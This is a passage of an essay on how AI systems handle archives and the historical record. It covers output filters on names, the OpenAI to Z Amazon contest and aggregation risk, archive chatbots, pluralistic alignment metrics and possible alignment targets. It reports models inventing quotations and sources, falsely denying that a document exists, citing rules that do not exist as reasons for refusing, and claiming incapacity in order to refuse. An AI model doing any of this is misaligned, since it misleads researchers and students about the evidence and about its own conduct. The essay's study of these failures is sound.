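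For a model, the closest equivalent is an output filter on the name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it let ChatGPT use the name again. ChatGPT also refused to name Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal. An earlier version had falsely claimed that he went to prison for it. The filter blocked that claim along with the true account of what he did, which reflects well on him.

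### What a refusal lacks

A closure is easier to accept if people can see it, learn the reason, challenge it and expect it to end, and if somebody keeps a record of the decision. Archives don't always manage all of this, but AI systems usually do much worse:

| | Well-run archival closure | Removed search result | Model's open refusal | Model's silent omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reason stated? | Yes, at least in general terms | Not to the person searching | Sometimes, but it may be wrong | No |
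| Is the gap visible? | Yes, in the catalogue | Barely | Yes | No |
| Does it expire? | Usually on a set date or after a review | Not automatically | No set date, though an update may change it | No set date |
| Can someone appeal? | Yes, often to an outside body | The person named can, but the searcher can't | Users can complain, but usually nobody has to rule on it | Only if someone notices |
| Is it logged? | Yes | By the search company | Perhaps in the company's own records | Probably not as a decision to withhold |

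Silently omitting part of a record is worse than openly refusing to show it, because the omission leads people to false conclusions. A historian who sees that nine minutes of the cannery interview are closed can wait until 2045, ask the archive for access, or warn readers that some evidence is missing. If the answer leaves out the beating without saying so, the historian may write that the strike was peaceful. An open refusal can still mislead people about its cause, as when models cited rules against criticising Xi Jinping that don't seem to exist.

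Silent mistakes also last longer. ChatGPT's trouble with the name "David Mayer" was so obvious that OpenAI soon fixed it. One man of that name was a historian of Victorian theatre. If ChatGPT had instead left him out of its answers about melodrama, hardly anyone would have noticed.

A refusal can itself reveal the secret. If an assistant declined to answer only when a named person had been an informer, its refusal would confirm that they had been one. Google handles a similar problem by showing a notice about possible removals on most searches for names in Europe, whether or not it has removed anything. An assistant could likewise decline every question about whether a private person was an informer and explain that it does so for everyone.

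### The OpenAI to Z Challenge

Archivists mostly judge one file at a time, but an AI system can reveal a secret by combining several files that are harmless on their own, as a contest in the Amazon showed.

On May 15, 2025, OpenAI (2025) invited people to look for unknown archaeological sites in the Amazon, mainly in Brazil, using its models and public data. The data included satellite images, colonial diaries, archaeological papers and lidar, which uses laser pulses to map the ground under trees. The prizes were $250,000, $100,000 and $50,000. According to DLINE, which reprinted the original contest page, they were to be paid half in cash and half in credit for OpenAI's services.

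OpenAI's *Checkpoints* suggested that entrants load two independent public sources and find at least five candidate places, which a second run had to reproduce to within 50 metres. They would then pick the best one, match it to a passage from a diary or an oral map, and compare it with a known site. OpenAI's *Starter Pack* suggested asking a model to extract every sentence in a diary that mentioned a river, a compass direction or a distance. Its sample submission was a latitude and longitude to five decimal places, precise to about a metre.

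Judges could give up to 20 points each for evidence, clarity, reproducibility, novelty and presentation, and none for consulting the people who lived nearby. Reproducibility is usually good in research, but here it also meant a looter could retrace the steps.

The Society for Brazilian Archaeology objected 11 days after the launch. In its letter, SAB (2025) pointed out that the heritage agency IPHAN regulates archaeological research in Brazil, and that nothing suggested IPHAN had agreed to the fieldwork OpenAI was offering the winners. OpenAI also hadn't mentioned consulting local communities, which the society argued an international convention on Indigenous peoples requires even for remote sensing. Many of these communities face threats to their land, and the society warned that using data about that land without their consent could do irreversible harm to their safety. It also criticized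 the plan to livestream unverified finds before a jury with no Amazon specialists.

*Where should archaeologists dig next?* (Ravindranath, 2025) reports that Brazil's Ministry of Indigenous Peoples demanded that OpenAI halt the contest until it clarified its aims. OpenAI replied that it was following local laws, talking to local institutions, and using only data already public. Sarah Parcak, an archaeologist on the jury, said the datasets offered to entrants left out areas known to contain uncontacted Indigenous groups. That was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't protect groups nobody knew about.

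The contest went ahead, and on August 28 OpenAI announced that a three-person team called Black Bean had won. The team had trained models on public lidar and satellite data, then used GPT-4o to compare known sites with unexplored forest. The team picked out 67 patches of about a square mile each, many of them near water, and had no plans to visit them. These were unconfirmed predictions, far less precise than the sample submission.

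*MPF decide investigada dona do ChatGPT por 'caça ao tesouro' na Amazônia* (Bonin, 2026) reported that Brazil's federal prosecutors decided in July 2026 to investigate OpenAI over the "treasure hunt". They feared it would expose sites to looting, according to *'Colonialismo científico' sobre povos originários* (Schanner, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In the same article, the society's president, Bruna Rocha, conceded that the data were already public.

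There seem to be buyers for Amazonian antiquities. *MPF quer saber como urna funerária do Marajó foi para casa de* (Gullino, 2026) reported in November that prosecutors were asking how a funerary urn, supposedly from the island of Marajó, had reached a German auction house. They had not yet established whether it came from Marajó or left Brazil legally, and nothing connects the urn to the contest.

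### Why "already public" isn't enough

OpenAI's reply is true of each source but doesn't settle whether the combination is safe. Suppose an eighteenth-century diary places a village two days' paddling above a river mouth, a lidar survey shows 400 raised shapes in the region, and a soil study maps the dark earth that old settlements leave behind. If a tenth of the shapes lie along the diary's stretch of river, and a twentieth of those are on dark earth, the number left is

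$$400 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 2$$

A looter can't search 400 places in a rainforest but might well visit two. No single document gave the location, and a reviewer who read each separately would probably have released all three.

The same thing happens with people. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching supposedly anonymous data with a public voter list. An AI system could identify the cannery worker's brother similarly. A wedding notice would give her maiden name, and the company's payroll would show which men with that surname drew wages during the strike. This would reveal her secret even if the nine closed minutes were never released.

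Historians have always combined sources, but the work used to be so slow that many secrets stayed hidden. Raina and Filip studied hundreds of entries to the OpenAI contest in *Disciplinary Legitimation in Open-Source Code Challenges for Archaeology* and found that entrants repeatedly presented AI as a way to reduce that work. In October 2026 the Google researcher Pietro Miotti set 48 AI agents to search public lidar images of about 1,200 square kilometres of Mexican jungle, and they flagged a Maya site overnight. He writes in *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72 Hours* that he sent the exact coordinates to Mexico's heritage institute in a confidential annex and left them out of his public account.

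Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* that archaeologists had already mapped the site. Miotti still handled the location sensibly, although someone with the same data might be able to match the lidar pictures he published of the hilltop.

Banning such combinations would be a mistake. MPF's *Guia de Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) para Investigações de Crimes Ambientais* (2026), from the same Brazilian prosecutors, explains how to use public databases against environmental crime. IPAM's *Discover to protect* (2025) notes that Brazilian authorities must protect archaeological sites, so finding a site can also protect it. The Amazônia Revelada project has identified more than 60 sites with the help of local people's traditional knowledge. An archaeologist quoted by Brasil de Fato says archaeology can prove a people lived somewhere when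 written documents suggest otherwise, so keeping every site secret could hurt the communities that secrecy is meant to help.

Regattieri (2025), in *Unpacking OpenAI’s Amazonian Archaeology Initiative*, prefers Amazônia Revelada because its researchers work with communities and have IPHAN's legal recognition. She is right that OpenAI could have done much the same. It could have required entrants to send exact locations privately to IPHAN and the communities concerned, and published only the methods and a rough region.

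### When privacy hides wrongdoing

Wrongdoers can use any of these reasons to withhold records. A bishop can cite his victims' privacy, a tribal council could call the minutes of a corrupt land deal sacred, and political censors can present a ban as protection for the public. An AI system that accepted every such claim would help them hide these records.

The Stasi law's most useful idea is to judge each passage by what it shows a person doing. Someone's conduct towards people under their power deserves much less protection than their illness, grief or family quarrels. By this test, the foreman's beating of a picketer should stay in the cannery story. The brother's name could be left out, since he only crossed a picket line and historians can explain the strike without naming him.

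The test is harder to apply when the same passage shows both. In 2000, during a scandal over secret donations to former chancellor Helmut Kohl's party, journalists wanted to see what the Stasi had collected on him. Kohl sued to block access as a victim of spying, and won in 2002. Parliament then loosened the law, and in 2004 a court allowed the release of some papers but not of recordings or transcripts of bugged conversations. This limit protects people who were bugged from having their conversations made public, but it could also keep a taped admission of corruption secret.

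The person whose conduct is in question therefore shouldn't make the final decision on the claim, and someone with no stake in it should be able to read the passage. But letting an outsider read sacred material may itself be a violation. The singer's clan shouldn't have to play the mourning song to a judge to prove what it is, when the anthropologist's notes or an elder from another clan could confirm that. Neither source could plausibly support a false claim that a set of accounts is a ceremony.

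Whoever closes a record should also withhold only what is necessary to prevent the harm. An archaeologist, for instance, can publish a site's age without its coordinates. A closure that protects a living person should normally end after that person's death. The mourning song won't become less sacred after a set number of years, so the clan should review its closure regularly instead of setting an expiry date.

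Evidence of a serious crime is a strong reason to open a record, but opening it doesn't always bring justice. In 2019 a Belfast court ruled the Boston College tapes unreliable and excluded them, and a man accused over Jean McConville's murder was cleared. It was reasonable for her children to want the tapes opened. But former paramilitaries now have good reason to refuse interviews, so historians may never learn what they would have said.

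## What changes when an archive's AI assistant answers questions

After an archive opens a record to the public, people still have to find it and read it. A catalogue only helps them find it. Some archives now also offer an AI assistant, which searches the collection and writes an answer from what it finds, so a user can learn from the records without reading any of them.

The European Parliament's archive launched an AI assistant built on Anthropic's Claude in October 2024. Euronews (2024) reported that the archives had previously been available only in French. The archive still offers the assistant and invites people to "chat directly with the Archive's documents". The Bibliothèque nationale du Luxembourg, the national library, has a similar chatbot for its digitised newspapers and links to it from its portal, eluxemburgensia.

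The US National Archives has moved more slowly. It planned to launch a public chatbot called Archie in December 2024, according to 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’*, though some employees had concerns. But the agency's *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, updated in February 2026, still lists a chat interface to its records as "planned for future pilot". A catalogue search that matches meanings as well as words is already in a pilot.

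### From question to answer

Suppose the county archive builds an assistant like the Parliament's and includes the cannery worker's interview, except for the nine closed minutes. In *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, Delépine (2025), who runs the Parliament's archives, explains how its assistant works.

Before anyone asks a question, software divides each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens. Another program turns each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and the archive stores the passages and numbers in an index. The open part of the interview would make about forty passages. If the worker names the foreman in one passage and calls him only "he" when she describes the beating in another, a search may return the beating without his name. The index leaves out records that nobody has digitised.

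When a user asks about the strike, the assistant searches the index twice. One search looks for names from the question. The other turns the question into numbers as well and looks for passages with similar ones:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's list of numbers and $d$ is the passage's. A score close to 1 means the question and the passage have similar meanings.

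Searching by meaning improves on searching a catalogue. It can connect "hajj" with "pilgrimage" and cope with some scanning errors, according to IWAC, a digital collection on Islam in West Africa. If someone asked about the strike, the county archive's assistant would probably find the cannery interview because it searches what the worker said, even though the catalogue entry doesn't mention a strike.

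The Parliament's assistant takes the ten best results from the first search and the twenty best from the second, ranks them again, and keeps at most eight. Eight passages come to 2,400 tokens, or fewer than 2,000 words. If the historian's forty other interviews also discuss the strike, the answer will leave most of them out.

The assistant also drops any passage whose score is below 40% of the best one's. Because this cut-off is relative, the best passage is always kept, however low its score. Unless another check removes that passage, the assistant will still have material to base an answer on even when the archive can't answer the question.

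Claude then writes the answer from the surviving passages. Delépine believes this keeps the model from making things up, known as hallucination. It should reduce hallucination, but a model can still misread a genuine document. eluxemburgensia's *F.A.Q* warns that its chatbot may miss relevant information even in the right articles, and that it sometimes answers from the wrong part of a long article. C2DH's *History's New Chatty Companion* (2024) reports that when historians tested the chatbot in 2024, a question about "Gustave Simon" brought up two men: the Nazi governor of occupied Luxembourg and a singer who taught music.

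The Parliament's own tests also produced at least one odd answer. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained the results of a 30-question trial in French, and its *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) reports that Claude named "Robert Schuman 7" as the first president of the European Commission. But ICCL also says the answer was about the first president of the Parliament, and Schuman did lead the Parliament's forerunner from 1958. The name may have been right and the 7 a stray footnote number. ICCL's stronger complaint is that the Parliament designed the system for researchers and archivists, then opened it to everyone without assessing how the general public would use it.

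Finally, the assistant cites its sources. The chatbot on eluxemburgensia lists every article it used, so readers can check its answer against them, but they can't tell from the list what the search missed.

### What the index leaves out

Luxembourg had a series of unsolved bombings in the mid-1980s, known as the Bommeleeër affair. The chatbot has little on them because most of the library's digitised newspapers predate the Second World War. When C2DH's historians tested the chatbot, the library's digitised run of the *Luxemburger Wort*, a leading daily, stopped at 1980. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the newspapers had shown little interest in the bombings.

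Publicity for the Parliament's assistant overstated its coverage. Anthropic advertised access to 2.1 million documents, but *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* (Finn and Khosrowi) cites a 2024 report that the assistant answered from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million, or 5%. The index may have grown since.

Some questions also need more documents than an assistant reads. eluxemburgensia warns that its chatbot can't list every opening date of the Schueberfouer, Luxembourg's annual funfair, unless a single article contains them all.

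### "Instant history"

The historian Finn and the philosopher Khosrowi worry less about individual errors than about what people will come to believe about archives. Officials chose what to write down, archivists chose what to keep and scan, and the software selected eight passages. Finn and Khosrowi argue that a chatbot makes these choices harder to see. The Parliament's website announced that its archives "now speak directly to citizens", and one person on LinkedIn welcomed the assistant because it made history available in a way that was "not filtered".

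They also argue that it blurs the line between evidence and interpretation. A historian looks widely for sources, asks who made each one and why, and compares them before deciding what they support. An assistant turns a few passages into a finished account in seconds. The Parliament's page told users to type a search and then to enter a question, as if finding documents and explaining them were the same task. One of its sample questions was "What was the Maastricht Treaty?"

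Authorship also becomes unclear. Readers can look up a historian's politics and training and allow for them. An assistant's answer combines the words of long-dead officials with the effects of the archive's settings, the model's training and the user's phrasing, and nobody can easily separate them. At the US National Archives, the pilot version of Archie called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some of the archivists.

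Finn and Khosrowi consider the objection that people misunderstood archives long before AI. They reply that AI assistants make this worse because the assistants are more error-prone and harder to question than the experts they seem to replace. This is plausible, but their evidence about the public is a few social media comments and a news article. They also concede in a footnote that summaries preserve dates and lists of meeting attendees better than they preserve interpretation. Many of the questions people ask an archive are about facts like these.

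### Two diaries that weren't online

Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, gives his students a paragraph from the diary of a 16-year-old girl he calls Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and Sand translated the excerpt. Neither the diary nor his translation is online. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots what she wrote about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944.

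Google's Gemini answered that Setsuko was a typist on the island and that her diary began "Now begins our cave life", a line that popular accounts of the battle take from a soldier's diary. ChatGPT made up several quotations. When Sand asked for sources, both made up more. DeepSeek answered, correctly, that it knew of no public record of such a diary.

Setsuko was at school in the Japanese countryside, not on Saipan, when she read a newspaper's version of an American report about civilians who had killed themselves on the island. She ended her diary entry by hoping to be "no weaker" than the women who died. Gemini said she lost her pride and became disillusioned, which is close to the opposite. A student who relied on that answer would get Setsuko's views wrong and miss how wartime propaganda reached her and what she made of it, which is what Sand uses the diary to teach.

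Sand suspects that invention is fundamental to generative AI, though he hesitates to generalise from one question, and DeepSeek's answer counts against his suspicion. He tested general chatbots, whereas an assistant that could answer only from an archive's index would have had less opportunity to invent a diary, provided it could report finding nothing.

Three months later, the Canadian historian Mark Humphries had a very different experience with another diary that wasn't online. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes asking OpenAI's model who drew an anonymous sketchbook, held at Yale's Beinecke Library, of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior. He had failed for years to identify the artist, and GPT-6.2 Astra found the answer in 22 minutes.

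Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model made the identification. The model found a Montreal fur trader's diary entry recording that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat, had left for the interior on June 6, 1808, which fitted the dates in the sketchbook. It then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned Chabot's own travel diary, which survives on microfilm. The model couldn't read the microfilm, but it predicted that the diary would prove the attribution.

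Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting and the route matched, and on June 18 Chabot had written "I made a sketch" about a view of Fort St. Joseph that appears in the book. The diary, about 162 pages long, is also an important find for historians of the fur trade. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary.

This was real historical research. Finn and Khosrowi describe models as producing likely word sequences and not analysing sources as people do. From that description, a reader would hardly expect a model to form a hypothesis and identify the document that would test it. But here too, the answer didn't replace the record. Humphries learned from it which record to read, and he knew enough about the period to recognise the proof when he saw it.

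### The same question on different days

Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, has used generative AI in her research for two and a half years. She reports building databases of archival material in days instead of months, and AI led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known about. But in *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes what happened when she asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938.

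ChatGPT first named the book's publisher, Julius Streicher, as its author, when Ernst Hiemer had written it. After she corrected this, ChatGPT pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she checked and found to be real. In a later session, it said Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to what it called a scholarly resource, but the page was a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

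She caught all of this because she already knew the subject. A student might have accepted the denial and never looked at Goebbels's diary. An expert can use an unreliable lead because checking it takes her a few minutes, but a false denial leaves even an expert without a lead to check.

Waddington has documented such failures on seven companies' systems and sorts them into four kinds. Models leave out whole bodies of knowledge, refuse requests while claiming to be incapable of them, misdescribe the material they are given, and give inconsistent accounts of sources and of their own behaviour. In one case, a model described the figures on an antisemitic German election poster as idealised "Aryans", when they were caricatures of Jewish politicians. A blind researcher who relied on that description would have taken the poster to mean the opposite of what it meant.

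Her examples are convincing, but she doesn't report how often each failure occurs, and some come from models that companies have since replaced. It is too early to accept her view that these failures are not bugs developers can fix. Omissions did persist between June 2025 and March 2026, though, when a newer model still left Indigenous practices out of an answer about managing forests.

### Reading handwriting

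AI has helped most clearly with work that few people have the time or skill to do. The US National Archives reports that it used AI in 2022 to read the handwritten names in the 1950 census, so people could search for their relatives on the day the records opened. By January 2025, models could transcribe and translate sixteenth-century Italian cursive (Willison, 2025).

Humphries has since given GPT-6.2 Astra a harder job, correcting an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 images. The model checked for misread figures by multiplying quantities by prices and comparing the results with the merchant's totals. It finished in a few hours and did better than GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5 had. However, account books are unusually easy to check this way, and arithmetic would not catch an error such as a misread name in a love letter.

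The gains in finding documents are harder to measure. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* reports an 80% cut in the time people spend searching and analysing documents, but Anthropic is advertising its own product. The figure also combines searching, where saving time is nearly always good, with analysis, where the slow work may be important.

### What readers remember

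People may remember more from an AI summary than from one written by a person. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in spring 2024. In the first, 193 Americans read either an expert blog post or a GPT-4o summary about the Seattle general strike, then answered factual questions. The second compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, apparently using the same participants and summaries as the experiment on readers' opinions.

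Readers of the AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of the human text both times. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of an AI summary did better than about 68% of those who read the human text. Knowing that AI had written the summary made no significant difference. The advantage held for men and women and across levels of income and education, although there were too few Black participants to be sure whether it held for them. Karell and colleagues think the AI texts may have been easier to read, since their sentences tended to be shorter.

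The first experiment favored the AI, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the questions and answers and told it to include the information. The second experiment's result is more convincing, because they used only questions that every text could answer. People answered immediately after reading, and nobody knows how much they remembered a month later.

People who read GPT-4o's deliberately slanted summaries also did better than Wikipedia's readers, so remembering facts from a text doesn't show that the selection of facts was fair. Both experiments are good evidence that an AI summary can replace an encyclopedia article, but they only compared one summary with another and didn't test whether an AI summary can replace the strikers' letters.

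### When an answer is enough

If someone wants to know who attended a committee meeting in 1965, an answer that cites the minutes is usually enough. The fact is short, it means the same outside the document, and anyone who doubts it can check the minutes. The same goes for a date or a vote, unless a lot depends on getting it right.

An answer can't replace a record when people need to know how someone saw events. Even an accurate summary of Setsuko's diary would lose most of what Sand's students learn by reading it. What the cannery worker chose to mention first is also evidence, and a summary would probably leave it out.

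An assistant's failure to find something is also weak evidence that the archive doesn't contain it. An assistant that has read eight passages can't rule out a mention in the rest of the collection. eluxemburgensia sensibly tells people to use its ordinary keyword search if they want every reference to a person or place.

Archives can make answers much easier to check by citing individual items, as the Virginia protocol does. Each citation should also include the item's provenance. ChatGPT's link to *Der Giftpilz* worked, but Waddington still had to open the file to find out who had produced that edition.

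An assistant should also state in each answer what it searched. The Parliament explains how its tool works in a disclaimer that users can hide. A user who asks about the cannery strike would be better served by a line under the answer stating that the assistant searched 41 interviews but not the union's minute books, and that nine minutes of one interview are closed until 2045.

The assistant must be able to report that it found nothing. C2DH's historians counted this ability among the Luxembourg chatbot's strengths. To do this reliably, a system like the Parliament's needs a minimum score that even the best passage must reach. If no passage reaches it, the system should report that it found no match in the records it searched, which is a much narrower claim than ChatGPT's denial that Goebbels had mentioned the book.

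Since the same question can get different answers on different days, users also need a copy of what they were told. A Portuguese archive project already lets people download their conversations with its assistant. Finn and Khosrowi recommend this so that historians can document how they used the tool. They also suggest that archives call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. The name would remind people that there are documents to read.

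An archive can also use AI without having it write about the past. At the National Archives Museum in Washington, AI has tagged about 2 million digital records and recommends some of them to visitors according to their interests. "We're not doing anything generative," a contractor said, according to TechRepublic's *National Archives Embraces AI to Modernize Its Museum*. The tags still affect which records visitors see, but visitors look at the records themselves.

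## What AI systems should be trained to do with the historical record

An archive can set rules for its own assistant, but many people will ask a general-purpose model instead, and its developer has to choose one standard for every archive. An alignment target is the rule or standard of behaviour that developers try to make an AI system follow. In post-training, people or other models typically score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so a target is of little use unless a scorer can tell which answers meet it.

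Disputes over the historical record suggest five things AI systems could be trained to do: stay faithful to documentary evidence, present multiple answers, defer to whoever has authority over a record, let users choose the perspective, and act as accountable stewards of the record.

### Fidelity to documentary evidence

An answer meets this target if records or scholarship support each of its factual claims and it includes every well-documented fact that would change a reader's view of what happened. The answer "employees recalled tensions with management" fails the second condition.

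Scorers can check claims against sources one at a time, but they need a separate check for omissions. Ortu and colleagues graded the less factual answers in their test on a four-point scale: stating the false version as truth, softening the facts, giving false balance, and being mostly accurate with some hedging. One of their prompts asked for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957. A tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals that year and contaminated villages, and officials hid the disaster. The model instead described the bursting of a dam that never existed.

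Developers can train a model for fidelity by rewarding it for quoting evidence, or for declining to answer when there is too little evidence. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) lists several such methods.

The best argument for fidelity is that people who disagree about what an event meant can still check the same documents. But models often misreport the documents they cite. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports with web sources. Among the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%.

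Those scores may be too harsh. A model graded the claims and failed any it could not judge with confidence, and a link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Newer models have come out since.

Even a perfectly faithful model would reproduce the record's gaps and lies. If the only surviving document about the beating were a police report that blamed the picketer, the model would have little other evidence. Fidelity is also no reason to withhold a true fact, such as the coordinates of a burial ground.

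### Plural answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. Below, $x$ is a question, $y$ is a possible answer and $M$ is the model:

| Form | Rule | What the model does when asked why the cannery workers struck |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | $M(x) = W(x)$, where $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers | Gives every reasonable explanation |
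| Steerable | $M(x, a)$ faithfully reflects a chosen perspective $a$ | Gives the union's explanation to someone who asks for it |
| Distributional | $P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$, where $G$ is a group of people | Gives each explanation as often as people in the group would |

The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

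Even if a model's answers collectively match a population's views, they can hide a minority's account from most readers, because each reader sees only a few of them. Suppose 70% of the town remembers the strike as a dispute over pay, and 30%, mostly night-shift families, remember it as a protest against unsafe machines. A model that gives one explanation per answer and matches these shares will mention only pay to about 700 of every 1,000 people who ask. Someone who asks three times still has a $0.7^3$, or 34%, chance of never hearing about the machines.

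A good average score can also hide a missing account. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. A common measure of the gap between two such distributions is

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P_M(y) - P_G(y)|$$

This comes to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks close, but the model never gives an answer that one in ten people hold.

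The Overton form suits history better because each reader gets all the accounts. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions, mostly about politics and personal values. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on each other's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort people into viewpoints. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave an answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Coverage is then

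$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints covered}}{\text{number of viewpoints found}}$$

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. The figure rose only to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models had covered it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The choice of score matters as much as the result. On a gun control question with six viewpoints, an answer that covered two of them would score 0.33 if each viewpoint counted equally, but 0.66 if the researchers weighted viewpoints by popularity, because 66% of participants held one of those two. A developer who trained on the weighted score would have little reason to include the night-shift families.

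Recent tests also found that models cover too little. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five fairly small models with people on two creativity tasks and on Harry Potter fan fiction. The models produced responses similar to 35–47% of the human ones, depending on the task, while an equally large second sample of people did so for about 89%. The models were most likely to miss unusual responses. Fan fiction isn't history, but a model that keeps to typical stories might also leave out unusual memories of the past.

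*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. A picketer's granddaughter who asks a model about the strike and mentions whose side she is on might therefore get fewer accounts of it than someone who reveals no view.

Developers can train models directly to give answers that include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier method combined several community-specific models with another that summarised them. This kind of training depends on the answers people get to compare, because they can't reward a perspective that none of those answers includes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In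 Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than models' responses did.

Training a model to match a population is harder. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried. One method combines models of different communities according to each community's share of the population. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

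The best argument for plural answers is that documents often can't settle why something happened or what it meant, and readers can't ask for an explanation they have never heard of. The main danger is false balance, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The second test is a bad one for historical facts, because denial of a massacre could pass it where a government has taught people for decades that the massacre never happened. For questions about whether something happened, developers should use only the evidence test.

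Somebody also has to decide which answers to include. Even for the invention of the radio, Guey and colleagues recognised the British physicist Oliver Lodge as a further claimant but left him out of their analysis of individual claimants. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism, and none of those that met their criteria tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or social group consider reasonable. A high score from a sample of Americans is therefore weak evidence that a model covers the views the Sámi consider reasonable.

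### Deference to whoever has authority over a record

Under this target, a system checks whether a person or body with recognised authority over a record has set conditions on it, and follows those conditions even if the record is true and already public. Researchers could test a system by giving it restricted and open records and counting how often it discloses what it should withhold and how often it withholds what it is free to share. They could also use the same records to train it.

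The open records matter because a system can get the right result for the wrong reason. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed organisations' decision policies. In one field, models made similarly accurate decisions even though their reasoning differed greatly in how closely it followed the policy. Likewise, a model might withhold the clan's mourning song only because it refuses all requests for sacred music. It would then also refuse a sacred song that the clan had chosen to publish.

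The best argument for deference is that the people concerned can see harms that outsiders miss. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) describes software that reads printed Lakota, a Native American language. The sources were in the public domain, but the researchers chose not to release or link to some of them because tribal members objected to making such material generally available. Training an AI system only for fidelity would not lead it to withhold material on these grounds.

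The same project shows how hard it can be to identify the authority. An outside organisation, the Lakota Language Consortium, created a standard spelling and sought copyright over cultural materials. Many community members object to having a standard. But Standing Rock, one of the Lakota communities, adopted the spelling because it is easier to teach, and calls it the "suggested" one. An AI system that deferred to the copyright holder could enforce an outsider's claim against the Lakota. Deferring to "the Lakota" would not settle the matter either, because they disagree about the standard.

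Some claims to authority are also very broad. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) calls on institutions to treat all data concerning Indigenous peoples as Indigenous data and to ensure that Indigenous peoples control its present and future use. If an AI system applied this rule to every newspaper report about a tribe, it could tell users very little about recent history.

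### The user's choice of perspective

This is steerable pluralism, with the user choosing the perspective. A system meets the target if it answers from that perspective in a way that people who hold it would recognise as their own.

A change in the answer isn't enough. If someone asks for an Inuit view of a relocation and gets a string of stereotypes, the model has responded to the instruction but told the user nothing about what Inuit think. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the instruction brings the model closer to real people's answers:

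$$\Delta = D(P_0, P_H) - D(P_a, P_H)$$

Here $P_H$ is the distribution of answers from people who hold the perspective, $P_0$ is the distribution of the model's answers without the instruction, $P_a$ is the distribution with the instruction, and $D$ measures the gap between two distributions. If $\Delta$ is positive, the model's answers have moved closer to those people's answers. A developer could reward such changes in training.

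If users can choose, no company has to decide on one account for everybody. But users can choose only from what a model will provide. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited wouldn't or couldn't argue for authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing but socially liberal ones. Some of those limits are probably deliberate. Meta's newer Llama models covered a wider range than its older ones, so developers can loosen the limits.

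The opposite failure is worse for history, because models usually comply with requests for a distorted account, as Ortu and colleagues found. Users can sensibly choose whose explanation of the famine to read, but not whether the famine happened. They also can't waive other people's rights. If a user asks for an informer's name and a neighbour takes revenge, the informer suffers rather than the user.

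### Accountable stewardship

AI systems should be trained to show the source of each important claim, mark what they have withheld and why, and give people a way to get errors corrected. When someone corrects an error, the system should also get it right in later answers, not just apologize in the same conversation.

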